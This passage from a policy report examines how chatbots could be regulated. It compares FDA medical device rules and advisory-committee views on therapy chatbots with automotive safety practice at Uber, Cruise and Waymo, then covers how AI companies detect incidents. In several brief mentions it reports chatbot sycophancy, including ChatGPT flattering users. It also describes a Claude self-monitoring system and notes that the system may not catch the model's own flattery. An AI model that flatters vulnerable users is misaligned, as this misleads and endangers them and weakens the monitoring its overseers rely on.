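The pilot stalled at the next stage, when the FDA tried the approach on new products. The agency could formally use it only for De Novo applications, and the nine companies produced few of those. Any special controls from the pilot would also have applied to later products from companies outside it. The FDA could not require participants to supply extra information. They volunteered a good deal, but it was too varied to turn into a consistent method. The FDA had also started the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid narrowing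 the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support decisions about products.

The pilot ended in September 2022 without leading to a permanent programme. The FDA concluded that it would need new legislation to create one.

Legislation alone would not have been enough, because the FDA also found limits to what an appraisal can show. It could not yet identify any group of low-risk products for which appraising the company would be sufficient. For moderate-risk products, it found that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity in all cases. It still thought appraisals could shorten reviews by covering the practices a company uses for all its products.

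This conclusion fits ChatGPT's sycophancy failure. OpenAI would probably have done well in several of the nine categories in April 2025, but an appraisal of the company would not have revealed how its new model behaved.

The pilot did not establish that companies with better indicators make safer products. The FDA listed the link between rigorous processes and safe software among its "fundamental premises" and did not compare the companies' indicators with patient injuries.

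Three months after the pilot ended, Congress passed a narrower measure that gave the FDA explicit authority to approve change control plans. Under a plan, the FDA judges specific changes to a specific product, so it does not have to decide how far to trust the company as a whole.

### Do the rules produce safety or paperwork?

Software developers often complain, with some justification, that device rules make them write documents that nobody uses. The Johner Institute has seen even large corporations write two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. The auditors' version can't make the product safer if developers never read it. Lenz describes similar duplication at companies that produce data for their quality system and then have to rearrange it for the FDA.

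The Johner Institute says that IEC 62304 permits iterative development, though many developers believe that the standards rule out **agile** development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and revises its plans as it learns. IEC 62304 lists planning, requirements, design and testing in that order, which can easily be read as requiring a team to finish each stage before starting the next. The institute criticises a draft of the second edition for mentioning agile methods while illustrating development with a diagram that suggests the opposite. Under the committee's more recent plans, which suit software teams better, the rigour required would depend on the risk, and pair programming, in which two developers write code together, would count as the lightest form of design review.

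The evidence that agile methods work under these rules comes mostly from people who use the methods or advise on them. Engineers at Abbott, which makes medical tests, reported in 2009 that an agile project had cost less and taken less time than an earlier traditional one. The two projects differed in other respects, and the engineers were assessing their own work. The FDA's pilot with nine companies adds some support, since the agency found companies that make health software using agile development, automated testing and continuous delivery. The agency did not measure whether those practices made the products safer.

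The better defence of the paperwork is that some records are irreplaceable. Without a limit written down in advance, the company with the insulin chatbot could have justified releasing the update by comparing 39 errors against 40. It also needed a record of versions to find out which model had misread a user's weight. A long requirements document written for an auditor has no comparable use. Software teams can automate much of the useful record-keeping, because their tools already log each change, who approved it and which tests it passed. The risk analysis still takes people's time, and a company can check whether that time is well spent by asking its developers when they last changed a design because of the analysis.

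## When a chatbot counts as a medical device

A company has to meet these requirements only if its software is a medical device, and most chatbots are not. Under US law, this depends mainly on the product's **intended use**, the purpose its maker claims for it. Software is a device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA looks for that intention in the product's label, advertisements and design.

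### One conversation, three products

A user tells a chatbot that they have cried every day for three weeks and see no reason to get up. The chatbot asks what they used to enjoy, suggests a ten-minute walk tomorrow morning and offers to ask afterwards how it went. Therapists use this technique, called behavioural activation, to treat depression. Three fictional companies could offer the same conversation under different claims:

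| What the company claims | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|
| "Treats major depressive disorder" | Medical device, which needs FDA authorization |
| "Helps you manage everyday stress" | Wellness product, outside the device rules |
| "Answers your questions and helps with daily tasks" | General assistant, which the FDA does not currently regulate |

The danger to the user depends on what the chatbot writes and how ill the user is, and neither changes with the claim.

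### The wellness and decision support exclusions

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of software the act excludes, and two of them matter for chatbots.

The wellness exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA revised its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by a wellness app, a company may claim that its product helps with stress or mental sharpness, but claiming that it helps treat an anxiety disorder disqualifies the product from the exclusion.

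The exclusion for clinical decision support covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, who must be able to check the reasons for them independently. The FDA also revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026, and now tolerates some software that offers a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. A chatbot that advises patients directly can't use this exclusion, even if its advice is cautious, because its users are not health professionals. Consumer mental health apps therefore usually rely on the wellness exclusion. Neither exclusion's guidance document mentions AI.

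The FDA sometimes rejects a wellness label. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a fitness wristband with a feature that estimates blood pressure. Whoop called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA said a blood pressure reading is inherently tied to the diagnosis of hypertension, so Whoop was selling an unauthorized device. Whoop disputed this. Six months later, the FDA's revised wellness guidance moved closer to Whoop's position by allowing some wearables to report blood pressure for wellness purposes under certain conditions.

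The FDA could use the same reasoning against a "companion" chatbot that coaches users through depression. The reasoning would be harder to apply, because a blood pressure reading has an established medical meaning, while a conversation can move from small talk to treatment and back within a few messages.

### What the advisory committee wanted from a therapy chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to judge a hypothetical therapy chatbot that made a medical claim. In the FDA's scenario, a doctor has diagnosed an adult with major depressive disorder. The patient is often tearful and has refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a large language model that imitates a conversation with a therapist. The patient uses it alone at home.

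The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members expected earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. They worried that the chatbot might invent facts, serve some groups of patients worse than others, or deteriorate as the data it received changed. It might also miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They discussed several safeguards:

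- A clinician examines the patient first, because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause similar symptoms.
- The patient and clinician agree in advance what to do if the symptoms get worse.
- The patient can reach further help, including emergency services, with a single tap.
- The app reminds the patient what it is for and how long to use it.
- The prescriber can see how the patient is using it.

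The committee also wanted a common scale for a device's autonomy, like the levels used for self-driving cars, and a label stating clearly that the chatbot is not a human therapist.

Members wanted trials to enroll participants who resemble real patients, and analyses to count missed warnings and harms as well as improvements. The law firm Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) adds that companies should test a chatbot under clinical supervision before testing it with less supervision. Patricia Arean, a former official at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested reporting the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to use a treatment for one extra person to be harmed. If 3% of the chatbot's users got worse, against 2% of a comparison group, the number would be 100. A small trial could not reliably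 detect a difference of that size, for the same reason that OpenAI's small A/B tests measure rare harms poorly.

The committee doubted that a waiting list was a suitable comparison. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarizes such a trial, in which users of a generative AI chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. The result is encouraging, but those on the list know they are getting nothing, so some of the improvement may have come from attention and the expectation of help, which a simpler app might also provide. A trial against human therapy or a basic self-help program would be a harder test.

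The FDA then changed the product in stages. The company would first sell it without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis. Next, the chatbot would diagnose and treat people who had never seen a clinician about their symptoms, and finally it would cover several conditions related to sadness. Members were more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They suggested trials might need to show that an autonomous version works as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials. They warned of self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

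For patients aged 21 and under, the committee wanted a separate design for each age group, advice from child psychiatrists, large controlled trials and limits on screen time. It also asked for a clear distinction between wellness products and medical care, so that one does not gradually become the other.

The committee had good reason to worry more about these versions, because many of its safeguards depend on the prescriber. Without one, nobody examines the patient first, agrees a plan for a crisis or reviews how the chatbot is being used. Yet the version that covers many conditions, with no clinician or prior diagnosis, is the closest to how people already use general assistants. A November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

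### The discussion paper of August 2026

Nine months after the meeting, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers every medical specialty. It is not guidance and changes no policy. The paper sorts software by how independently it acts and by how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output.

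Software can have four levels of independence: it can give information without directing the user, direct the user to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act on its own. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes the FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both are only advice. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

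The FDA would judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. It would also assess realistic conversations as a whole. For example, a user might ask how antidepressants affect sleep and get a general explanation. Twenty messages later, the chatbot might tell the same user to skip tonight's dose. A company that tested only the opening question would miss the dangerous advice and classify the chatbot as informational. The FDA would count sending too many people to hospital as a failure, as well as sending too few.

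The paper proposes evaluating these devices somewhat the way doctors are evaluated. The company would first run standard tests on the finished product, including its instructions and safeguards, and not just on the underlying model. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a clinic but its output does not affect anyone's care. Riskier products might need a clinical trial.

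The most controversial idea would bring device regulation closer to how web companies work. The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorized, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before release tests only one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

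The argument is weaker for harms that a rollback cannot undo, such as a suicide. The FDA may also be less willing to make this trade than the paper implies. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that existing guidance already allows a similar trade for some devices, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

The FDA's paper also does not explain which functions are devices, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This question matters most to makers of general assistants. Without an answer, a company can place its chatbot in the highest-risk part of the FDA's chart and still conclude that the chart doesn't apply to it.

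### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the two measures of risk but did not want them to become a new system of legal categories. It warned that sharp lines between levels would encourage manufacturers to design around them instead of reducing risk. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples.

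The Chamber also objected to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It contrasted a tool that prepares a patient for an appointment with one that recommends changing medication immediately. The distinction is sound, but a therapy chatbot that someone uses alone is more like the second tool, because no clinician sees the advice before the user acts on it.

*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, asked for manufacturers to be accountable for their products and for joint federal and state trial programs. The group also favored predetermined change control plans. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes a more basic objection from some lawyers, who questioned the FDA's authority over software that can do a doctor's work.

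A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive in September that the paper would inform future guidance. The guidance could take years to appear. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed several years later.

### What the FDA has authorized

By late 2026 the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health. Moen counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on 29 September and found no such device. The FDA acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, but GAO reached the same conclusion as Moen on 20 November. The FDA has authorized other psychiatric software. In July 2026, for instance, it cleared Motivista, an app without conversational AI that people with schizophrenia use alongside care from a clinician.

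It is less clear whether the FDA has authorized generative AI for any other condition. The health department said in September that the FDA had not. Innolitics, however, counts a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as an authorized generative AI device. The product uses a language model to talk to patients, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. Both may be right if the FDA does not regard a product as a generative AI device when the model's role is this limited.

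### How companies respond to the boundary

Woebot Health and OpenAI ended up on opposite sides of the line between medical devices and other software. Woebot offered a mental health chatbot. Its staff wrote most of the replies in advance, which greatly limited the risk of invented advice. The company sought FDA authorization for a treatment for postpartum depression. It closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

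In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT that lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. It said the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and launched it without FDA authorization.

The comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the safer product to shut down, because Woebot was a small company that also faced competition from newer AI. But companies clearly have an incentive to avoid FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in health care were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

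The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real patients without first obtaining authorization, provided that a clinician supervises the treatment. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot could produce the evidence the committee wanted, but a general assistant that people use without a clinician would not qualify for it.

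The boundary may discourage safety features. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee weighs guardrails for generative AI* that if a wellness chatbot detects suicidal users and responds with a crisis plan, the FDA might see this as evidence of a medical purpose. A company whose hazard analysis shows that its chatbot misses indirect statements of suicidal intent would then have a legal reason not to fix the problem. The Chamber asked the FDA to clarify that safeguards do not by themselves turn software into a device. The FDA could do this for crisis detection without exempting products that claim to treat depression.

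### Should the label decide?

The case for the boundary rests partly on access. Nearly half of the people in the United States who need mental health support do not get it, according to Hogan Lovells, and a general assistant is available at any hour. People can read a book about depression without a regulator's permission, and it would be odd to require permission for a chatbot to explain the same facts. If every answer about health made an assistant a medical device, its maker might have to wait for authorization before each significant update, or might stop the assistant from discussing health at all, even to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

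These arguments are stronger for chatbots that give information than for those that give treatment. A chatbot that leads a depressed person through weeks of exercises is doing a therapist's work, whatever its maker calls it. Under the present rules, a company that openly offers treatment has to run trials, investigate complaints and apply to the FDA, but it can skip all three if it offers the same conversations and disclaims any medical purpose. The committee's safeguards would therefore apply to a product that nobody is yet authorized to sell, but not to the assistants that people already confide in.

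Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Deciding what to regulate is difficult because the same assistant also writes emails and plans holidays. Lawmakers could impose duties that apply only in particular situations, such as when a user mentions suicide, as some state laws on companion chatbots now do. The company would have to protect that user even if it had never claimed to provide health care.

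## How software companies adopted automotive safety practice

Several companies that have built self-driving cars have backgrounds similar to those of the chatbot companies. Uber started as a ride-hailing app, Waymo as a research project at Google, and Cruise as a San Francisco start-up. But they entered an industry that already had safety standards, and investigators have since publicly described how some of these companies worked.

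### Three standards and the gap each one fills

The car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces this idea to a chain of definitions in ISO 26262, a standard first published in 2011. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a car braking hard on an empty motorway because of a faulty sensor.

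**ISO 21448** covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. For example, low sun might dazzle a camera so that the car fails to brake for a cyclist. The camera and the software both work as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the conditions. Engineers call this field the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

Neither standard covers how to show that a driverless car is safe as a whole. **UL 4600**, published in 2020, does this by calling for a safety case for the entire autonomous product. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024), who both worked for the autonomous vehicle safety company Edge Case Research, write that safety cases have since become a best practice for autonomous vehicles. A timeline by Lieu (2021), of the self-driving company Aurora, dates the practice in the oil industry to 1990, when an inquiry recommended it after the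 Piper Alpha disaster.

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in vehicles. It extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that learn from data, such as a program that recognises pedestrians. The training data for these components matters as much as the code, so a team has to check whether the data covers the situations the car will encounter.

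### Rating a hazard in a car and in a chatbot

ISO 26262 tells a team how much care a hazard deserves. The team gives the hazard three scores:

| Score | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injury | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
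| 3 | Death, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | Not used | More than 10% of driving time | Not used |

Suppose both headlights go out on an unlit road at night. A crash could kill someone, so severity is 3. If people spend about 5% of their driving time on such roads, exposure is 3. Most drivers could brake safely to a stop, but perhaps one in twenty could not, so controllability is 2.

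The standard uses a table to convert the scores into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D. Adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. The headlights total 8, so they need level B. Steering that suddenly turns the wheels at speed scores 3, 4 and 3, so it is level D and requires much stricter design and testing.

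Now take a chatbot with a software fault that stops its crisis panel from appearing when a user is suicidal. The severity is clearly 3, but the other two scores depend on choices that the standard does not settle. Suppose suicidal thoughts come up in 0.2% of all conversations, but in most of the conversations of a user who is in crisis:

| How the team measures exposure | User who is calm enough to call a friend | User who is alone and exhausted |
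|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, no special level | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, level B |
| Share of this user's conversations | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, level B | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, level D |

The same fault can therefore get the highest rating or none at all. Carmakers avoid much of this trouble because they can measure how often people drive in the dark, and because ISO 26262 lets them assume a licensed driver who is fit to drive. A chatbot company can't make a similar assumption about its users, because the crisis that makes the missing panel dangerous also makes the user less able to find help without it. The company also has to estimate exposure with a classifier, which will miss users who express suicidal thoughts indirectly.

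Chatbot teams can still use part of the method, which is to ask who could prevent the harm once something has gone wrong. For a suicidal user, they should assume the worst controllability score. Designers of driverless cars have to do something similar, because nobody in the car is responsible for taking over.

### Uber before and after the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The hazard was controllable in principle, since an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, but the operator was looking at a phone that was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, called this distraction the probable cause in *Collision Between Vehicle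 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and it discarded her previous positions with each change, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also had no way to represent a pedestrian who intended to cross outside a crosswalk.

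Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take control. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, which was no longer possible. The software did not malfunction, so the failure belongs under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.

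Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, and its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. But its developers had left the situation out of the software. A hazard analysis involving both the developers and the operator trainers could have revealed the omission.

Nobody at Uber had the job of making that connection. The unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. Those duties fell to the head of operations, who had no experience of safety management. Uber had also removed several protections:

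- Late in 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars.
- It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations.
- It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

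Uber did not reach even the FDA's first level of maturity, which is following a documented process. For example, it had a written drug-testing policy but had never tested this operator.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and did not resume until December 2018. By then it had created a separate safety department, led by people with long experience in safety management, including aviation. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. Engineers made Volvo's automatic braking work alongside Uber's software, which they also revised to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software avoided the crash.

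Uber was slower to produce a written argument for safety. *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a review on the blog Safe Autonomy, welcomed the company's plan to write a safety case but criticized it for not explaining how it would prove its cars safe, other than by driving them until failures became rare. In July 2019 Uber published a framework for a safety case, and engineers on a safety mailing list disagreed about its value. Martin (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, credited Uber with acting "without a regulator making them" when its competitors had published only marketing material. Martyn Thomas (2019) objected that Uber had stated goals but avoided the hard questions, such as how safe is safe enough. Both were right, because Uber had shown what it intended to argue but not the evidence.

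The NTSB concluded that Uber's changes had begun to address the problems. Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish its safety management system, a company-wide set of policies, risk controls and checks of the kind airlines use. Uber never finished it, because it agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora.

### Cruise's account of a collision

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, so in STPA's terms the car took a safe action in the wrong context.

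The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with the authorities afterwards, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. Cruise had a modern web company's tools for handling incidents. An automatic alert went out within 20 minutes, and more than 200 employees joined a virtual "war room" at some point. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted there that the car had moved after the impact. The full video had been ready since 2:14, but the system notified nobody until 6:28 because it was waiting for the rest of the car's data. Google's quota program similarly failed to notify anyone of the cut it had scheduled.

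More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met government officials that day. Cruise planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to the federal road safety agency. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing those reports.

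Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Senior managers had focused on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. According to one interviewee, staff abandoned the company's written plan for serious incidents because it was "too manually intensive". When safety and engineering staff asked about taking the cars off the road, the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. They also disbanded the crisis team within a day.

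The findings are limited because Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the firm, which did not interview regulators or judge whether the cars or the company's safety processes were adequate. The firm found no proof that employees had meant to mislead anyone. Yet Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving the government a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year.

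California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the collision. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, but it had lost permission to operate in its home city because of how it handled the regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The case is a warning for chatbot companies because Cruise's habits are normal in the software industry. During an outage, a web company shares information freely among its engineers and tells the public less, which may be acceptable. But after an injury, a regulator needs the facts that look worst for the company, and someone has to be responsible for providing them.

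### Waymo's safety framework and its freeway ban

Waymo published its approach before any comparable crisis. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review that the company's cars must pass before they operate in a new place or under new conditions. After launch, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the measurements on which it based its approval. Waymo thus combines the safety engineer's practice of arguing for safety before release with the web team's practice of checking against data afterward.

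Waymo's later safety case approach examines hazards at three levels, which *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) lists as architecture, behaviour and operations. A failed brake computer would be an architectural hazard, a bad turn a behavioural one, and slow help for a stranded car an operational one. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each level. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) adds that Waymo also assesses how credible its own argument is and keeps revising it as it gains experience. According to Google, which has the same parent company, Waymo also uses STPA.

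Waymo has data that no chatbot company can match. It publishes comparisons of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers, and reports fewer injury crashes. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* notes that Waymo uses its accident records and mileage to defend its claim that the risk is not unreasonable.

Such comparisons are useful evidence about injuries, although Waymo does the analysis itself. They show much less about deaths, which are rare. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 200 million miles of average driving would include only two or three.

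On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite their good average safety record, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so the department acted on hazards and near misses without waiting for a loss.

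That decision is consistent with *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which argues that being safer than human drivers overall is not enough, partly because a new technology can transfer risk from some people to others. For example, Waymo's passengers might be safer than in an ordinary taxi while road workers are in more danger, and the overall average would not show this. Sycophancy in a chatbot can similarly be concentrated in conversations about relationships or spirituality.

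Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was cautious, since the order applied only to California. But it was the second freeway halt of the year, so Waymo may not have fully addressed the underlying problem the first time.

### What engineers report

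Studies of the engineers who do this work mostly cover established car companies and other safety-critical industries. *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (2018), a review of earlier research, found that agile methods had changed most software development but largely bypassed safety-critical software. It noted that Google, Apple and Amazon were by then moving into the car market, which put pressure on carmakers to release software more often. Carmakers were therefore adapting to software companies as well.

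*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of whom worked mainly on cars. Twenty-nine expected machine learning to become important in their organisations' safety-critical products, and 30 rated simulated test cases as a moderately or extremely promising way to test such products. OpenAI now uses a similar method when it tests ChatGPT on simulated users in distress. The survey was small, most respondents worked in Europe, and it measured their expectations rather than the methods' results.

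Six years later, the car industry still had trouble combining software development with safety work, according to *An Exploration of Agile Methods in the Automotive Industry* (2024). The review suggests tools to help safety engineers join agile teams. It also cites an industry report that named psychological safety, people's confidence that they can speak up, as a continuing problem. Carmakers find this hard even after years of practice under ISO 26262, so a chatbot company should not expect to solve it by adopting a standard.

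These studies don't compare teams that follow the standards with teams that do not, so they leave open how much the standards reduce harm.

### What made the companies change

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe had the clearest effect. Uber set up a safety department, put second operators in its cars and changed its software afterward, though most of the problems had been visible earlier. User deaths and lawsuits also put pressure on chatbot companies, and Google added mental health safeguards to Gemini after a user's suicide. But this pressure is weaker because it is harder to establish what caused a death. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second, but they have no comparable way to test whether a person who died by suicide would have lived without the chatbot.

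Permits let regulators act quickly. California could stop Cruise within weeks and restrict Waymo before anyone was hurt. Arizona required no application from Uber when testing began, so the company could operate there without a safety plan, and the governor suspended its testing only after the crash. A general chatbot needs no comparable permit in the United States, so its maker does not have to satisfy a regulator to stay in business.

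Hiring safety specialists helped Uber, and any chatbot company could do the same. The NTSB thought Uber's organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. Uber put its specialists in a department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Without that independence, they might have had little influence over the schedule.

Partners also influence software companies' safety practice, but unevenly. Carmakers commonly require suppliers to follow ISO 26262, and Volvo worked with Uber to restore the emergency braking. In August 2019 Uber joined Ford, General Motors and Toyota in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which writes safety practices (*Uber ATG Joins SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota*, 2019). Yet General Motors, which owned about 79% of Cruise, let it run largely on its own, so the carmaker's century of experience did little for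 Cruise's dealings with regulators. For chatbot companies, the equivalent pressure would come from business customers such as hospitals and banks, which, unlike users of a free app, can demand safety evidence before signing a contract.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A self-driving company can restrict its cars to certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these limits the **operational design domain**. When Uber resumed testing, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. When Waymo withdrew from freeways, its cars kept running on city streets. A chatbot has no such boundary, because a user can turn a conversation about a job application into one about suicide.

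Cars also have a natural unit of use, the mile, so Waymo can compare its injuries per million miles with those of human drivers. A chatbot company can count conversations, but one may last a minute and another six hours. The right human comparison is also unclear, because a suicidal user might otherwise have talked to a friend, a therapist or nobody.

A chatbot company can reasonably be expected to do what Uber failed to do before 2018: give someone responsibility for safety, act on dangers its own staff already know about, and check that people follow its rules. These steps don't depend on miles driven, but Waymo's crash comparison does, so it would be unfair to expect a chatbot company to produce one.

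A company could treat individual chatbot features, such as voice calls, memory of past conversations or a health section, as separate domains, each with its own launch conditions. If a feature later failed its conditions, the company could switch it off and leave the rest of the chatbot running, as Waymo did with freeway driving.

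## How AI companies find and investigate chatbot incidents

A chatbot company may never learn that a conversation harmed someone, whereas car crash investigators have a wreck, a witness or a recording to work from. Web companies have a well-practised routine for outages in which they detect a fault, grade its severity, contain it, look for the cause, publish an account and check the repairs. AI companies have applied much of this routine to what their models write and do, with mixed results.

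### Detection

Server monitoring does not detect harmful replies, so the company has to rely on ratings, complaints, automated monitoring of conversations, journalists and lawsuits.

People harmed by a chatbot are often the least likely to complain, because they may like the harmful reply or never connect it with the harm that followed. If a user dies, the family may not learn of the conversation until someone unlocks the user's phone.

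Even a large number of complaints can be hard to interpret. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to report poor answers, which at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

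Complaints jumped on the day of the routine change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. Its tests had missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Status entries quoted in Willison (2025) show that the bug lasted about a month, until 4 September. Many of the affected users were programmers, who could see that their code was broken and said so in public, whereas a lonely user whom a chatbot flatters has no such clear sign that something is wrong.

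Automated monitoring can find incidents that nobody has reported. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying. Claude records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about a million false alarms daily, so reviewers need the urgency score to decide which conversations to read first.

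These figures compare one classifier with another, so they leave out any harm that both miss. The system looks for users who misuse Claude, for instance to attack a computer network, not for users whom Claude has misled. A model prone to flattery might also be bad at detecting it in its own responses.

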